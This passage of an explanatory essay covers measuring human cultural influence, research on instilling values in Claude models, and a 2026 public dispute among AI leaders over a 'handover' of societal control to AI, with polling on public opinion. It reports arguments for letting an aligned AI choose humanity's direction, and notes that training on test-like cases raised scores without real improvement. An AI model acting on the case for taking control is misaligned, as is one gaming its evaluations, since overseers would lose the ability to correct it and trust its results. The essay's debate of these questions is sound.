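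*Memetic Capture* proposes to measure people's influence with a weighted average of four quantities: the share of popular works that people mainly made, the share of distribution decisions that people took, how much people dealt with other people instead of AI, and how diverse AI output was. Suppose a country scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 with equal weights, for an index of 0.5. If the share of human-made works fell to 0.3 while the diversity of AI output rose to 0.8, the index would still be 0.5. To catch such declines, the proposal requires a review whenever any one of the four quantities drops too quickly. Deciding who "mainly made" a song that a musician and a model wrote together would still be difficult.

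Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed seats for minority cultures, would set limits that regulators would have to follow. The assemblies would meet on an 18-month cycle, and because AI can change a lot in that time, new kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release. The plan addresses whose values AI should be held to. A rule that held every model to the values of its developers, or of one large country, could harm small cultures in the way people fear AI will harm all cultures. But requiring prior permission would also give a majority, or a nervous regulator, power over new art and unpopular ideas, and any country that adopted the plan would have to resist competitive pressure from countries that didn't.

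### Can people pass their values on to AI?

Laws and assemblies can bind AI only as well as developers can carry out what they require. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from being tempted. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised test scores, but separate audits found no matching improvement.

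Parents and teachers will recognise this pattern. A child who has learned only which answers please the teacher may behave badly when the questions change, while one who understands the reasons can apply them elsewhere. The comparison is limited because nobody knows whether the model understood the reasons or picked up a broader habit of sounding like a thoughtful adviser, and that habit shaped what it did.

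Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over much better than others on the tests they used, while Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI with a hospital or an army should give more weight to Lindsey's statement, since one good method doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations nobody thought to test.

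If an AI failed to act on the right values in one of every 10,000 decisions, and its copies together made a million decisions a day, they would go wrong about 100 times a day. People could tolerate that if the mistakes were small, scattered and easy to reverse, but not if one mistake could cause a catastrophe or if all the copies made the same mistake at once.

A reader of Hanson's post on digital minds noticed that this problem would affect the AIs too. An AI would have a reason not to build an improved version of itself if it could not be sure that version would share its goals. So if values are hard to pass on, the first very capable AIs might be more cautious about building successors than people are. They might also, like today's companies, know about the problem and keep going because of their rivals.

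"Held to human values" can also mean two things. Developers can try to give an AI good values, or people can keep the power to correct it whatever its values are. Keeping that power matters more while training is unreliable. It also answers part of Hanson's complaint, because people who can correct an AI can let its norms change in ways they approve of, so they don't have to freeze the values of 2026. It doesn't address his deeper worry that the norms of the people approving the changes are drifting too.

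### The handover dispute

Even if an AI has good values, the question of who should be in charge remains open. An AI could share human values perfectly and rule people, or have odd norms of its own and stay under human control. In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry began arguing in public about a handover, a deliberate transfer of lasting control over society from people to AI.

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people don't all think this is good but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with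 a note that the views were Ball's own.

Others defend a handover on its merits. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, and says "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". His argument depends mostly on the AI being aligned, which Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish. Lindsey's remark about poor generalisation suggests that developers are far from doing so. Teslo also asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in.

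Axios reported on 25 November that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions at the company and on earlier remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible future economy in which AIs distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps by rules derived from human values. Mills also reported Amodei's view that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills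 that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

She quoted two rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that efficiency and security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating tasks could save many lives but might need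 limits where it destroyed jobs too fast or let AI build the next AI with too little supervision.

He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story. It also reports that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, so the two chief executives publicly agree on this point.

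Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his previous remarks, though Castro says Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. Williams doesn't believe it, and argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The remark about life-critical cases fits the denial fairly easily, because a car's braking system makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone. The essay's AI-run economy is harder to reconcile with the denial, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing,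 but Amodei offered it as one possibility, not a plan.

His distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a single task, but *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the problem of what happens when the tasks add up. One AI sorts job applications, another drafts a minister's briefings, and a third picks the news that voters read. None of them governs, but people who depend on all three may no longer decide very much, even though nobody approved a handover. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5, 10 or 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

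In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Will Marshall's *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), an opinion piece published in TIME the next day, says the world is nearing a point where "key decision-making across global society" could pass to machines.

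The public has clearer views than the executives. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success, and Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the answers:

| Opinion | Share who hold it |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
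| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Sampling error for a sample of that size is only about two points. The wording probably matters more, since people may differ about which decisions are "major", and the poll covers one country. Respondents were also judging a world they haven't lived in. But the poll is evidence against the claim that a handover would have public consent, and it suggests that Americans can still recognise the loss that *Memetic Capture* predicts will keep people from noticing it. It also gives Hanson little reason to worry that Americans will love AIs too much.

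People who oppose a handover still need a way to avoid one. Mowshowitz thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover, but that these leaders have nothing better to offer. He sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan". He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control through monitoring and aligned AIs that stay ahead of misaligned ones. The proposal would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad as a handover, which is not to build superintelligent AI.
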